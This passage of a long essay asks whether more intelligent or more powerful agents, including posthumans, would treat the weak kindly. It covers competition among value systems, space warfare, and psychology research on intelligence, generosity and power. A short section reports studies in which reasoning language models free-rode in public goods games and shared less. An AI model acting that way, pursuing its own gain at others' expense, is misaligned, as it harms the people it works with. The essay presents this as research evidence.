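The strategy-stealing assumption can also fail when competitors have no shared loss to avoid. Carlsmith's clearest example is an agent with "locust-like" values, such as the grower in the table, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose an altruist and an agent that wants to make paperclips are racing to settle the universe, and each could travel 1% faster by burning up every galaxy it reached. They have good reason to agree not to, because a burned galaxy can't be used to make people happy or to make paperclips. A locust-like agent would refuse that agreement, since it doesn't want to keep the galaxy for anything. The altruist must then either burn galaxies too or fall behind.

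Carlsmith describes several other ways in which the assumption could fail:

- **Moral constraints.** An agent who won't lie or steal may lose to one who will. This costs her something whenever cheating pays, though honest agents may also find better partners.
- **Harmful strategies that work.** The most competitive way to run an economy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. If a kind agent copied it, she would be causing what she wanted to prevent. Carlsmith warns that the success of liberal societies over about a century tells us little about all the political systems that might be possible.
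- **Vulnerable dependants.** An agent that cares about frail biological humans has to protect them, and its enemies can threaten them. A rival that cares about nobody can't be blackmailed in this way.
- **The cost of preventing value drift.** An altruist has to make sure that her copies and successors still care about what she cares about. A rival that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip the checks and experiment more freely.

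Competition is especially hard on altruists who protect the powerless. A posthuman who did so would have more to defend and no help from those she protected, while one who was kind only to her equals would have allies who could defend themselves. If the protector spent 1% of her resources on the powerless every year, she would fall behind exactly as the altruist in the table did.

Value drift could be just as damaging. Suppose an altruist's values have a 99.9% chance of surviving each time she redesigns herself. The chance that they survive 1,000 redesigns is about 37%, and the chance that they survive 5,000 is under 1%. Careful checking would improve the odds but slow her down. Her values might also change without any copying error. After centuries of gathering resources to help people later, she might come to value the resources for themselves, as misers do with money.

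So the assumption fails for some possible rivals, but this is less damaging than it sounds. When an audience member pressed him, Carlsmith conceded that choosing the rival from all possible value systems was a little like cheating. A cruel agent may have scruples or dependants of its own, and some bad aims are a handicap. He also pointed out that competitors don't form a simple ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. The practical question is whether anyone will create agents that want only growth, or whether competition will gradually produce them. Carlsmith sees some pressure in that direction, because agents that start to value power for its own sake may get ahead of those that don't.

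### Does kindness slow a spaceship down?

Carl Shulman considered the same rivals in 2012, in a discussion of space settlement that Tomasik compares with Christiano's argument. Shulman calls the benevolent civilisation the Eudaimonians and the other the Locusts, and he thinks they would spread almost equally fast. The Eudaimonians could send out self-copying probes that spread at nearly full speed, and start creating happy lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies they could.

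Waiting to create good lives need not slow the Eudaimonians much. A probe would already carry an enormous amount of data for navigation and engineering, and an instruction to create good lives later might add only a billionth to it. Most of the probe's mass would be fuel, engines and machinery, so the extra data might slow it by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall about a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, which could easily matter less than a collision with a stray rock.

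Shulman notes that the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the race has to end. With unlimited room, even this tiny disadvantage would eventually decide the race. Error-correcting codes could also protect the probes' instructions far better than living things protect their genes, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn up the last galaxies they reached. Shulman's figures are rough guesses, but with them he answers Hanson's worry about colonists who burn everything to stay in front, provided the probes stick to the plan for billions of years.

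These arguments don't cover a Locust that wins by burning galaxies for a large gain in speed. Shulman's Eudaimonians would also burn some resources if that saved more in the end. How much would be left depends on poorly understood physics and on whether the Eudaimonians could keep the galaxies they had settled once the two civilisations met.

One reader of Carlsmith's argument put the chance that defence would have the advantage in space at about 80%. On that estimate, taking no precautions against locust-like agents would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. Like Hanson, this reader expected that holding a settled place would take far fewer resources than capturing it. But the most efficient structures for using a star's energy may be easy targets, and avoiding them would make defence take more resources than it first appears.

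Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that space warfare favours the defender. He expects advanced civilisations to live in billions of moving habitats and to see incoming missiles when they brake, according to an anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* objects that he ignores how much a laser beam spreads over 2.5 million light years, roughly the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Over that distance, infrared light from a mirror one kilometre wide would spread across more than 20 billion kilometres, over twice the width of Neptune's orbit. But this spreading would also hinder an attacker firing from another galaxy, so it doesn't show that attack would win.

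A more serious danger is a weapon that destroys without conquering. Physicists have discussed vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A comment in the same exchange put the chance that some civilisation could trigger it at around 40%, based on what the best-informed people the commenter had heard from believed. If it can be triggered, a very small group could ruin everyone else's plans, and the ability to defend a galaxy against conquest would offer little protection.

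Strong defences also protect cruel rulers. If a distant colony tortured its inhabitants, kinder neighbours might have no way to stop it. So even if altruists could never lose their own share of the universe, they might be unable to help a great many powerless beings elsewhere.

### The price of limiting competition

Carlsmith says that if some values win because they are bad, the usual remedy is to stop agents with those values from appearing or growing too strong. A government might ban the creation of locust-like agents. If that weren't enough, it might limit reproduction, space settlement, weapons or technical progress.

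In the table's example, someone could force the grower to give away 1% a year too. The altruist would then keep pace with the grower without abandoning anyone. An egoist who also feared the grower might vote for such a rule, but the grower would never agree to it, so somebody would need the power to enforce it for as long as the grower existed.

Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A government strong enough to decide which minds may exist would have the dangers of Bostrom's singleton, and it could also be incompetent, like a guild that keeps out newcomers. He doubts anyone could foresee enough to make the controls work, since competition also happens inside governments and perhaps inside individual minds. A civilisation that had restrained itself would also be at a disadvantage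 if a locust-like one arrived from elsewhere, though Carlsmith thinks life is probably too rare for this to be likely.

The label "locust" is also open to abuse, since a ruler could apply it to any group growing faster than his own. In discussion, Carlsmith regretted using the word so much, because it makes other beings sound like pests. He also thinks a world of such agents might be less empty than people assume. They would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and that intelligence might bring consciousness with it. They might cooperate with one another, but he sees less reason to think they would be nice to the weak.

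He still concludes that the best futures would require substantial restrictions on competition, at least against agents like these. Whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends partly on how long they have to last. A ban during a short period of settlement, after which everyone could defend what they had, would be far less dangerous than permanent control over who may be born.

### What each side has to assume

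Christiano's argument works only if altruists plan as well as their rivals and can pass their values on. Any continuing disadvantage from kindness must also be very small, or the competition must be short enough that the disadvantage doesn't add up. If altruists are in the minority, they must be able to keep what they gain without the majority's consent. Finally, the patient people who inherit the future must be mostly kind, and selection for patience does nothing to ensure this.

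For the pessimists to be right, someone must create a ruthless agent, or competition must produce one, before anyone can prevent it. The agent's advantage must also be large or long-lasting, and altruists must be unable to copy that advantage without giving up what they care about. If the agent's only advantage were a single head start, altruists would keep a constant share of the universe instead of dwindling to nothing.

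Crawford adds a reason why altruists might not compete as hard as Christiano expects. People who care about the distant future, and know how little they understand it, may hesitate to do anything drastic and irreversible. They may also doubt their own values and want time to reflect before imposing them on everyone. People with short-term aims have fewer reasons to wait, and they can change the long-term future without meaning to, for example by reshaping institutions for their own benefit. So altruists could be slower to act even if every strategy were available to them. This caution might prevent terrible mistakes, but it would put them at a serious disadvantage if the most important resources went to whoever moved first.

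## Are more intelligent agents more cooperative or kinder?

Psychologists and economists can't test posthumans, but they have compared people who score high and low on intelligence tests. The positions described so far predict different results. Pearce's argument implies that more intelligent people should be kinder, even when kindness doesn't benefit them. Persson and Savulescu would expect them to be more capable but no kinder. If agents do whatever helps them get ahead, more intelligent people should cooperate only when it benefits them. The orthogonality thesis makes no prediction, since it is only about which minds are possible.

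Pearce could dismiss some of this evidence, since he thinks IQ tests leave out the ability to grasp what others feel. Studies of that ability are more relevant to his argument. But both kinds of study cover only the human range of ability, and patterns in their results may not continue far beyond it.

### Cooperation in repeated games

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested whether groups of more intelligent people cooperate more. University students took a Raven test, which involves completing visual patterns, and returned two days later to play a game for money. The researchers put high scorers in one session and low scorers in another, without telling them why.

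The game was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation paid 48 points each and mutual defection paid 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, and when a game ended everyone moved to a new partner.

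The two groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. High scorers then cooperated more and more, reaching rates of 80 to 90%, while low scorers stayed at about 40%.

Proto and colleagues found good evidence that kindness doesn't explain this. When they cut the chance of another round to 50% in other sessions, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers. They also asked players afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, and the two groups gave similar answers.

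A shorter game might matter so much because cooperation is a much better bet in a longer one, even for a player who cares only about points. A pair plays four rounds on average when the chance of continuing is 75%, and two when it is 50%. If a player's partner cooperates until betrayed and then defects for good, cooperating throughout earns the player 67 points more than defecting from the start in the longer game, but only 21 more in the shorter one. If the partner always defects, a player who cooperates in the first round and then gives up earns 13 points less than by defecting from the start, in either game.

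Low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but could lose them far more later. High scorers were at least as ready as low scorers to punish a partner who had defected. In a game where defecting brought no immediate gain, the groups cooperated about equally. *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), by the same economists, describes the cooperation of more intelligent players as "payoff sensitive and not automatic".

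The foresight of more able people can still benefit less able ones. In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose in both groups and their earnings converged, so the high scorers don't seem to have exploited the low scorers. Players in sessions of low scorers earned about 3.5 points a round less than players in the mixed sessions. But the low scorers in the mixed sessions could retaliate, and nobody knew which players had scored low.

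In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. High scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In one version of another game, where both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different outcome, high scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred. Posthumans would know that ordinary humans were less able, so they might cooperate with humans less than the mixed sessions suggest, even while humans still had something to offer.

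Other experiments also link intelligence to cooperation. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities since 1959. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test. This is weaker evidence than a comparison between individuals, because universities with high scores differ from others in many ways, including how rich their students are. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014), in *Average Player Traits as Predictors of Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested individual players and found that pairs with higher average Raven scores cooperated more often over ten rounds.

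Together these studies are fairly strong evidence that able agents are better at reciprocal cooperation. They suggest that the farmer with the sluice will keep it open as long as her neighbour controls the only road, but they provide almost no evidence about what she will do once someone builds a second road and she no longer depends on her neighbour's.

### Gifts that nobody can repay

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two strangers play anonymously, with no later rounds to consider. Each does better by defecting, yet roughly half of people cooperate. Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), in *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*, report that more intelligent people are less likely to cooperate. They had predicted this, on the theory that human brains evolved for a world without anonymous one-off encounters and that more intelligent people more easily grasp how unusual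 the experiment is.

If this explanation is right, some of the less able players cooperated out of a habit that serves them well in ordinary life, without fully realising that cooperating couldn't benefit them in this game. That would make the game a less reliable measure of kindness, because the result depends partly on who understood the rules.

Laboratory games such as the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money with a stranger who has no say, have produced conflicting results. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) lists four studies in which more intelligent people gave or cooperated less, two that found no link and three in which they were more generous.

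In *Too smart to be selfish?*, Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2013) found that the link between intelligence and generosity depended on how each was measured. Students with better grades were more selfish in the dictator game but more generous on a separate test of how they would share money. Students with higher SAT scores were more generous. The researchers suggest that grades depend more on motivation than SAT scores do, so some of the apparent effect of intelligence could be due to motivation.

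### What Swedish tax records show

Elinder and Erixson's 2025 study is far larger than any laboratory experiment and uses data on real gifts. Nearly all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1979 took an intelligence test at 18 or 19, when they enlisted for military service. The economists linked the scores of more than 1.2 million of these men to tax records of charitable donations from 2012 to 2015. They counted a man as a donor if he had made at least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) or more.

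For each additional standard deviation of intelligence, about 15 IQ points, a man was 7.1 percentage points more likely to give. That is a relative increase of 41%, which implies that about 17% of the men gave. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest. The correlation works out to roughly 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of that size is enough to matter across a population but predicts little about any particular man.

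Clever men may have grown up with richer or more generous parents. To allow for this, Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of twin brothers and also adjusted for a measure of personality. A brother who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence was 4.7 percentage points more likely to give. So background and personality explain a good part of the link, but probably not all of it. Adjusting for education, income, marriage and children changed the result only slightly. They acknowledge that something they didn't measure may have made one brother both cleverer and more generous.

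This is the best evidence for Pearce's prediction, since most people who give to charity are helping strangers who will never repay them. But Elinder and Erixson list several reasons why clever people might give more. They may understand other people's needs better, which is close to Pearce's view. They may also be able to earn the money back more easily, give to show off their ability, or see how generosity will benefit them later. The twin results count somewhat against the explanation about money, because adjusting for income made so little difference, but they don't distinguish between the others.

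The study also uses a low threshold for generosity, counting a man who gave $20 once in four years the same as one who gave a tenth of his income. Humans who depended on posthumans might need them to make much larger sacrifices.

### How clever people describe themselves

Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined the results of 272 studies and found no relationship between intelligence and agreeableness, the broad trait that covers kindness, trust and willingness to cooperate. We might expect to see one in personality questionnaires if intelligent people give more because they care more. In a smaller survey, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) asked people how much they had given to charity and how many hours they had volunteered, and found almost no relationship between intelligence and either measure.

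| Measure | Number of people | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity, from tax records (Elinder and Erixson) | about 1.27 million | about 0.19 |
| Self-rated altruism (Elinder and Erixson) | 581 | about 0.15 |
| Self-reported donations (Erceg and colleagues) | 662 | 0.01 |
| Self-reported volunteering (Erceg and colleagues) | 662 | −0.06 |
| Agreeableness (Anglim and colleagues) | 104,048 | 0.00 |
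| Altruism questionnaire (Anglim and colleagues) | 28,635 | −0.07 |
| Compassion questionnaire (Anglim and colleagues) | 3,044 | 0.10 |

For comparison, the correlation between intelligence and openness to new ideas was 0.25.

Intelligent people could give more to charity without being warmer, because it takes some thought to choose a charity, judge its claims and recognise that money will help someone far away. Such giving would fit Harris's view that reasoning can extend concern to people out of sight. It would also help the powerless, who are often out of sight, but it isn't the same as the shared feeling that Pearce describes.

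The evidence is slightly more positive for values than for character. Anglim and Marty (2024) studied 15,552 Australians who took intelligence tests and completed questionnaires while applying for jobs. More intelligent applicants put more weight on benevolence (here, mainly the welfare of people close to them) and universalism (the welfare of everyone). However, the links were weak, according to PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, and job applicants have an obvious reason to present themselves well. Less encouragingly, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates found in two British samples that people with higher cognitive ability endorsed moral intuitions less strongly, as PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* reports.

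Intelligence may also have more effect on whom people dislike than on how many people they dislike. *Answering Unresolved Questions About the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Prejudice* (Brandt and Crawford, 2016) used a representative sample of 5,914 Americans. People with lower cognitive ability showed more prejudice against groups seen as liberal or unconventional, and against groups whose members have little choice about belonging. People with higher cognitive ability showed more prejudice against groups seen as conservative or conventional, and against groups whose members are thought to have chosen to belong. People who refused enhancement on traditional grounds would be seen both as conventional and as having chosen their group.

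### Violence

Elinder and Erixson cite several studies in which less intelligent people were more likely to commit crimes, but the lower crime rate among more intelligent people is weak evidence that they are kinder.

Poverty, exposure to lead or a violent home could both lower a boy's test scores and make him more likely to hit someone. Comparing brothers removes some of these influences, but not an injury or illness that affected only one of them. Convictions also miss offenders the police never catch, and clever offenders may be harder to catch. A man with a good job has more to lose from a prison sentence, so he may control his temper for the same reason that high scorers cooperated with their partners.

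A person who never attacks anyone may be restrained rather than kind. Crime statistics also mostly record individuals' illegal acts, so they omit a minister who legally drives thousands of people off their land by decree. Posthumans would be likely to make the laws, so if they harmed humans, the harm would probably be more like the minister's than a mugger's. So even if intelligence reduces violent crime, which is plausible, we learn little from it about how the strong treat people who can't take them to court.

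### Reading feelings and caring about them

One study of students gives some support to Pearce's link between understanding what others feel and caring about it. PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (2020) reports that more intelligent students said they helped others more. Two parts of empathy, taking another person's perspective and feeling concern for them, helped to explain this, as did seeing oneself as a moral person. But the students reported their own behaviour, and people who like to think of themselves as moral may well overstate how helpful they are.

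Babić Čikeš and Tomašić Humer (2023), in *Ability and Trait Emotional Intelligence*, gave 331 university students two tests of emotional intelligence, meaning skill at dealing with emotions, and also asked them to rate their own emotional skills. Students who rated themselves highly reported more helpful behaviour, but test scores were not linked to how helpful students said they were.

*Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* comes closer to separating the two abilities. In its experiments, the people who did most for others tended to have more concern for others' feelings and less emotional apathy. People who were better at taking another's perspective also helped more, and those with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy helped less, but both measures overlapped heavily with concern and apathy. Concern seems to explain most of the difference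 in helping. This suggests that improving how well people read each other might not be enough to make them kinder unless it also made them care. It doesn't refute Pearce, who would say that an apathetic person hasn't fully understood.

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, which pooled 143 studies, found no meaningful link between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people coldly for gain). The only exception was a small negative link with the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy. Callousness seems to be about as common among clever people as among others, which is enough to support Persson and Savulescu's warning about cleverer wrongdoers.

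### Language models

Some posthumans might be artificial minds, and researchers can vary reasoning ability directly in language models. Two studies, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models shared or cooperated less.

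*Corrupted by Reasoning* found that reasoning language models tended to become free-riders in public goods games. In a typical game, four players have ten tokens each. The organiser doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20 tokens. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15 each.

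At face value, this is evidence against the idea that better reasoning makes an agent generous, and it resembles the finding that intelligent people defect more in one-shot games. But it is weak evidence about posthumans, because the models' training may explain the result. Developers train reasoning models heavily on problems with correct answers, and a description of tokens and payoffs looks much like an economics textbook exercise, where the correct answer is often to contribute nothing. They also train models to be helpful and agreeable, which may equally explain why ordinary models are generous. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of better reasoning on an agent's motives.

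It is also unclear whether a model gains anything from winning tokens, or whether anyone is worse off when it keeps them. Pearce would deny that the models have the kind of understanding he means. The studies are more relevant to Bostrom's worry about artificial minds, because they suggest that developers can make a system better at reasoning without making it more generous.

### Separating foresight from benevolence

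A better test would put the same people in situations that differ only in whether a partner can return a favor. Suppose high scorers share 20 points more than low scorers when the partner can, and 5 points more when he can't. Foresight would then account for most of the difference, and benevolence for at most a quarter. If the gap stayed at 20, Pearce's prediction would look much stronger. Researchers would need to check that everyone understood the rules, or low scorers might seem generous only because they expected a second round.

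Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality in economic games and grouped the games by what players could do, such as exploit a partner or return a favour. Traits generally predicted behaviour best in games that gave people a chance to express them. A similar analysis of intelligence would show whether more intelligent people are kinder only when a partner can respond.

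Whether people help in private matters too, because a donor can earn a reputation even if the recipient never repays him. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* reports that the link between social class and helpful behaviour was 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private. If the link between intelligence and helpful behaviour shrank in the same way, much of it would probably be due to reputation.

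The recipients should include people whom the players know to be less able, since Lambrecht and colleagues found that this knowledge reduced trust. Helping should also require a substantial sacrifice. Almost anyone might give a stranger a dollar, but a posthuman who wanted the land under a human city would have to give up something valuable to leave it alone.

Even a perfect comparison between people wouldn't show what happens when one person's intelligence changes, as it would with enhancement. The nearest evidence is about decline. Elinder and Erixson cite a study by Russell James that followed elderly Americans and found they gave less to charity as their mental abilities declined. They may have become less generous, or they may have been ill, worried about the cost of care, or no longer in control of their own money. A trial of a drug that improved thinking could avoid some of these problems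 if the researchers also recorded what people gave when nobody could see them or repay them.

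## What power does to those who hold it

In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton, who had published a history of the popes, to complain that Creighton judged powerful men too gently. "Power tends to corrupt," he wrote, "and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He added that great men are almost always bad men.

Acton could have been right about great men for several reasons. Power may change people's motives, or it may only give them more chances to act on the motives they already had. Ruthless people may also be better at getting power. A society deciding whom to enhance would need to know which of these is true, because choosing kind candidates helps much less if power then makes them less kind.

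### Managers who could cut pay

In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis ran an early experiment on how power affects those who hold it. Twenty-eight business students supervised workers on a simulated task. Half of the students could raise or cut a worker's pay or transfer the worker, while the other half could only talk to the workers. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the students with these powers made 198 attempts to influence workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them (16%). They rated their workers lower than the students without powers did, and fewer of them wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke (35%, compared with 79%).

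Students without powers were also almost three times as likely as those with powers to think that a worker tried hard because he wanted to. A manager who threatens to cut someone's pay and then sees him work faster will probably credit the threat, and may come to think of the worker as someone who works only when pushed. The students didn't have to be cruel to end up thinking less of the people they controlled. A posthuman who could directly alter a person's mood might find it even harder to give that person credit for anything.

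With 14 students in each group, though, the difference over coffee is about six people. MacLellan found no published replication and ran a small pilot, in which managers hardly ever used their powers. He suggests that open use of power at work may have become less acceptable. His pilot covered only 28 attempts at leadership, so it can't overturn Kipnis's result, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on that result.

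### Bolder people

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, define power as the capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. Their approach-inhibition theory holds that powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel better, think more automatically and act with less restraint, while people without power pay more attention to threats, feel worse, think more carefully and hold back. The theory predicts that power makes people bolder, which can be bad or good for others, since a bold person might shout at a waiter or jump into a river to save a child.

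Tyler Sabey and colleagues tested the theory in *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), which combines 1,712 results from 813 samples and 269,534 participants. The theory held up well. Power was more strongly associated with boldness and attention to rewards than with a lack of caution. Power seemed to affect behaviour mostly through people's feelings and less through their thinking.

The W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* reports research linking power with helping others and speaking up, but also with aggression and sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine and says that it strengthens the tendencies a person already has. If he is right, power would make a kind person kinder, which would help anyone trying to select kind posthumans.

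However, finding more of both kinds of behaviour among powerful people doesn't show that different people are responsible for each. The same boss might pay for one employee's surgery and harass another. To find out whether power strengthens existing character, researchers have to measure character before they give anyone power. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh did something like this in 2001, when they asked students to divide work between themselves and people who weren't there. Students who generally felt responsible for others' needs took on more of the work, while those who generally expected a return for what they gave left more of it to the others. This supports Sabey, though doing some extra work is a small sacrifice.

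### Generosity with and without an audience

Sabey's analysis covers many kinds of behaviour, but Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, looked only at helping, giving and cooperating. They combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found that temporarily feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on these behaviours. It made little difference whether experimenters gave participants a powerful role or asked them to remember having power.

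The effect of power seemed to depend on whether anyone was watching. When others could see their actions, participants who felt powerful were more helpful than those who didn't, by about 0.75 of a standard deviation. When nobody could see, they were less helpful by about 0.37 of a standard deviation, though that difference could be due to chance. People who felt powerful also responded well to appeals that stressed what the helper would gain, but no better than others to appeals that stressed how the recipient would benefit.

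These comparisons rest on only 10 results for visible behaviour and 13 for hidden behaviour, since the other 83 didn't specify which it was. Some of the individual results Zhu and colleagues list also have confidence intervals with the opposite sign to the estimate, so the data may contain errors.

The two meta-analyses are still compatible, because power could make people much bolder without making them more generous on average. Praise is also a reward, so if power draws people towards rewards, we should expect powerful people to give more when giving will impress someone. That might benefit the powerless as long as the audience admires generosity towards them. For posthumans, the audience would probably be other posthumans, who might not care how humans are treated.

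In a third meta-analysis, by Junhui Wu and colleagues, the small link between higher social class and helpfulness nearly disappeared in private. According to PsyPost, it covers 471 studies and more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. The link was a little stronger when helping took real time or money (0.079) than when people only said they would help (0.039). Even the stronger link accounts for less than 1% of the differences in helpfulness between people. Class is also a poor measure of power, since a rich retiree may have no authority over anyone. The study still counts against the idea that privileged people are generally selfish.

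*Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) is more encouraging. It studies helpful acts that don't improve the helper's standing, which are closer to concern for the powerless than public generosity is. If the result holds up, it will be hard to explain powerful people's kindness entirely by their wish for praise.

Another doubt is whether psychologists' methods actually make people feel powerful. In a common method, participants spend a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over someone. One team reported that this improved people's golf putting and darts by more than 0.7 of a standard deviation. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tested 603 people on golf and other tasks and found an effect of only 0.09, which could easily have been zero. In one of their golf experiments,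 people who had written about having power didn't report feeling significantly more in charge than the others. This matters for research on kindness too, because 66 of the 106 results that Zhu and colleagues collected come from experiments that manipulated what people recalled or imagined. If writing for a few minutes often fails to make people feel powerful, studies that use it can't show what power does.

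### Leaders with real money

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by letting leaders decide how much other people were paid. In the first experiment, 162 Swiss business students led one or three followers, who were in the same room but didn't know which leader was theirs. A leader with one follower could leave the payments at 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points so that the follower got 20 more, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the follower's payment by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and reduced their followers' pay by 180.

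| Followers | Options | Chance that a leader took points from followers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% |

The most powerful leaders were therefore twice as likely as the least powerful to enrich themselves at their followers' expense. To explain this, Bendahan and colleagues use a simple model of a leader's satisfaction:

U = L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

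In Bendahan and colleagues' model, a leader starts with pay L and can move the payments in her own favour by an amount x, gaining l for each unit. The norm n is the largest x that others would consider fair. Each unit beyond n causes her discomfort c, so she exceeds the norm only if l is greater than c. They assume that c falls as her power p rises, so more powerful leaders find unfairness easier to tolerate.

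The results don't require this assumption. Suppose that breaking the norm at all makes a leader feel as bad as losing 80 points would. She will refuse to do it for 50 points but agree for 150, so she will look corrupt once she has the fourth option, even though her character hasn't changed. Three followers also share the loss, so each loses 20 points instead of 60, which a leader may find easier to accept. The experiment shows convincingly that people with more power to take from others are more likely to do it, but it doesn't show that their motives changed.

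The second experiment comes closer to doing so. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% said a leader should take points from followers. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. After five decisions, 72 of them got two more followers, and after another five they also got the more harmful option. Among leaders who had said beforehand that taking points was wrong, 47% of those whose power stayed low never took any in their last ten decisions, compared with only 19% of those who gained power.

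More than half of the low-power leaders broke their own rule too, so a little power was enough to tempt them. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty took less at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of gaining power. That effect was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone.

This counts against Sabey's claim that power strengthens whatever is already there, since honest people didn't become more resistant to temptation. But the test was a little unfair to honest people, because the leaders who gained power got a new way to harm their followers and no new way to help them. The participants were also business students, and MacLellan cites research in which business and economics students cooperated less than nurses. Nurses might have taken less at every level of power, but we don't know whether gaining power would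 have affected them less.

### From the laboratory to unchecked rule

A student who takes 150 points holds power only briefly, but a dictator may rule for thirty years surrounded by people afraid to contradict him. Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment seems closer to the dictator's situation. He randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and the guards forced prisoners to do push-ups and sleep on concrete. He stopped the experiment after six days. But the historian Thibault Le Texier later found that the experimenters had coached the guards, so we can't tell how much of the cruelty was due to power.

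Laboratory experiments may even get the direction of the effect wrong. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) combined 261 results and found that holding a powerful position makes people feel powerful, which makes them bolder, but that the position itself also makes them more cautious. One possible reason is that a real position comes with responsibilities, such as balancing a budget and answering to others, that a student who merely remembers being powerful doesn't have. But a field experiment with 108 managers, which Trevor Foulk describes in *Being the boss is not always good*, suggests that feeling powerful makes people treat others worse in real jobs too.

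Dictators also don't fit the approach-inhibition theory very well, since it predicts that powerful people will pay little attention to threats. Stalin was extremely powerful but saw threats everywhere, and much of his killing targeted people he thought might betray him. A posthuman ruler with no possible rivals would have less reason to fear betrayal, so it might kill fewer people. But it would also have less reason to worry about what its subjects would do if it treated them badly.

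### What accountability does

John Antonakis, who worked with Bendahan, told PsyPost that strong institutions are the key to restraining leaders. Their experiments didn't test this, but Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan did in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011). They used audits of local governments in Brazil, where mayors can serve only two terms in a row. Mayors who could run again stole 27% less than those who couldn't. All had roughly the same power over their towns, so this is good evidence that the prospect of an election restrains people. But the same mayor may begin to steal once he can't run again, so the prospect of an election doesn't make him kinder.

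In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel revised Acton's remark to say that power kills and absolute power kills absolutely. He estimated that governments killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding deaths in battle, and that dictatorships were responsible for nearly all of them.

Critics have disputed both Rummel's numbers and his explanation. In 2004, Tomislav Dulić examined the figures for Yugoslavia and concluded that they were much too high, partly because Rummel had used unreliable sources. War and revolution can produce both dictators and massacres, so some of the correlation may not be due to dictatorship. Barbara Harff partly addressed this in 2003 by comparing only countries already going through civil war or a collapse of government, and found that autocracies were still more likely than democracies to commit mass murder. Rummel's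 exact total is therefore doubtful, but the link between unaccountable government and mass killing seems real. Most dictators never attempt killing on that scale, however, so absolute power can't be a sufficient cause.

Accountability also mainly protects the people who can hold a ruler to account. In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), the sociologist Michael Mann argues that democratic settlers were often murderous towards the peoples whose land they took. The victims couldn't vote, and many voters wanted their land. A democracy of posthumans might treat its own citizens well and still neglect or harm humans who weren't citizens.

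### Who ends up in charge

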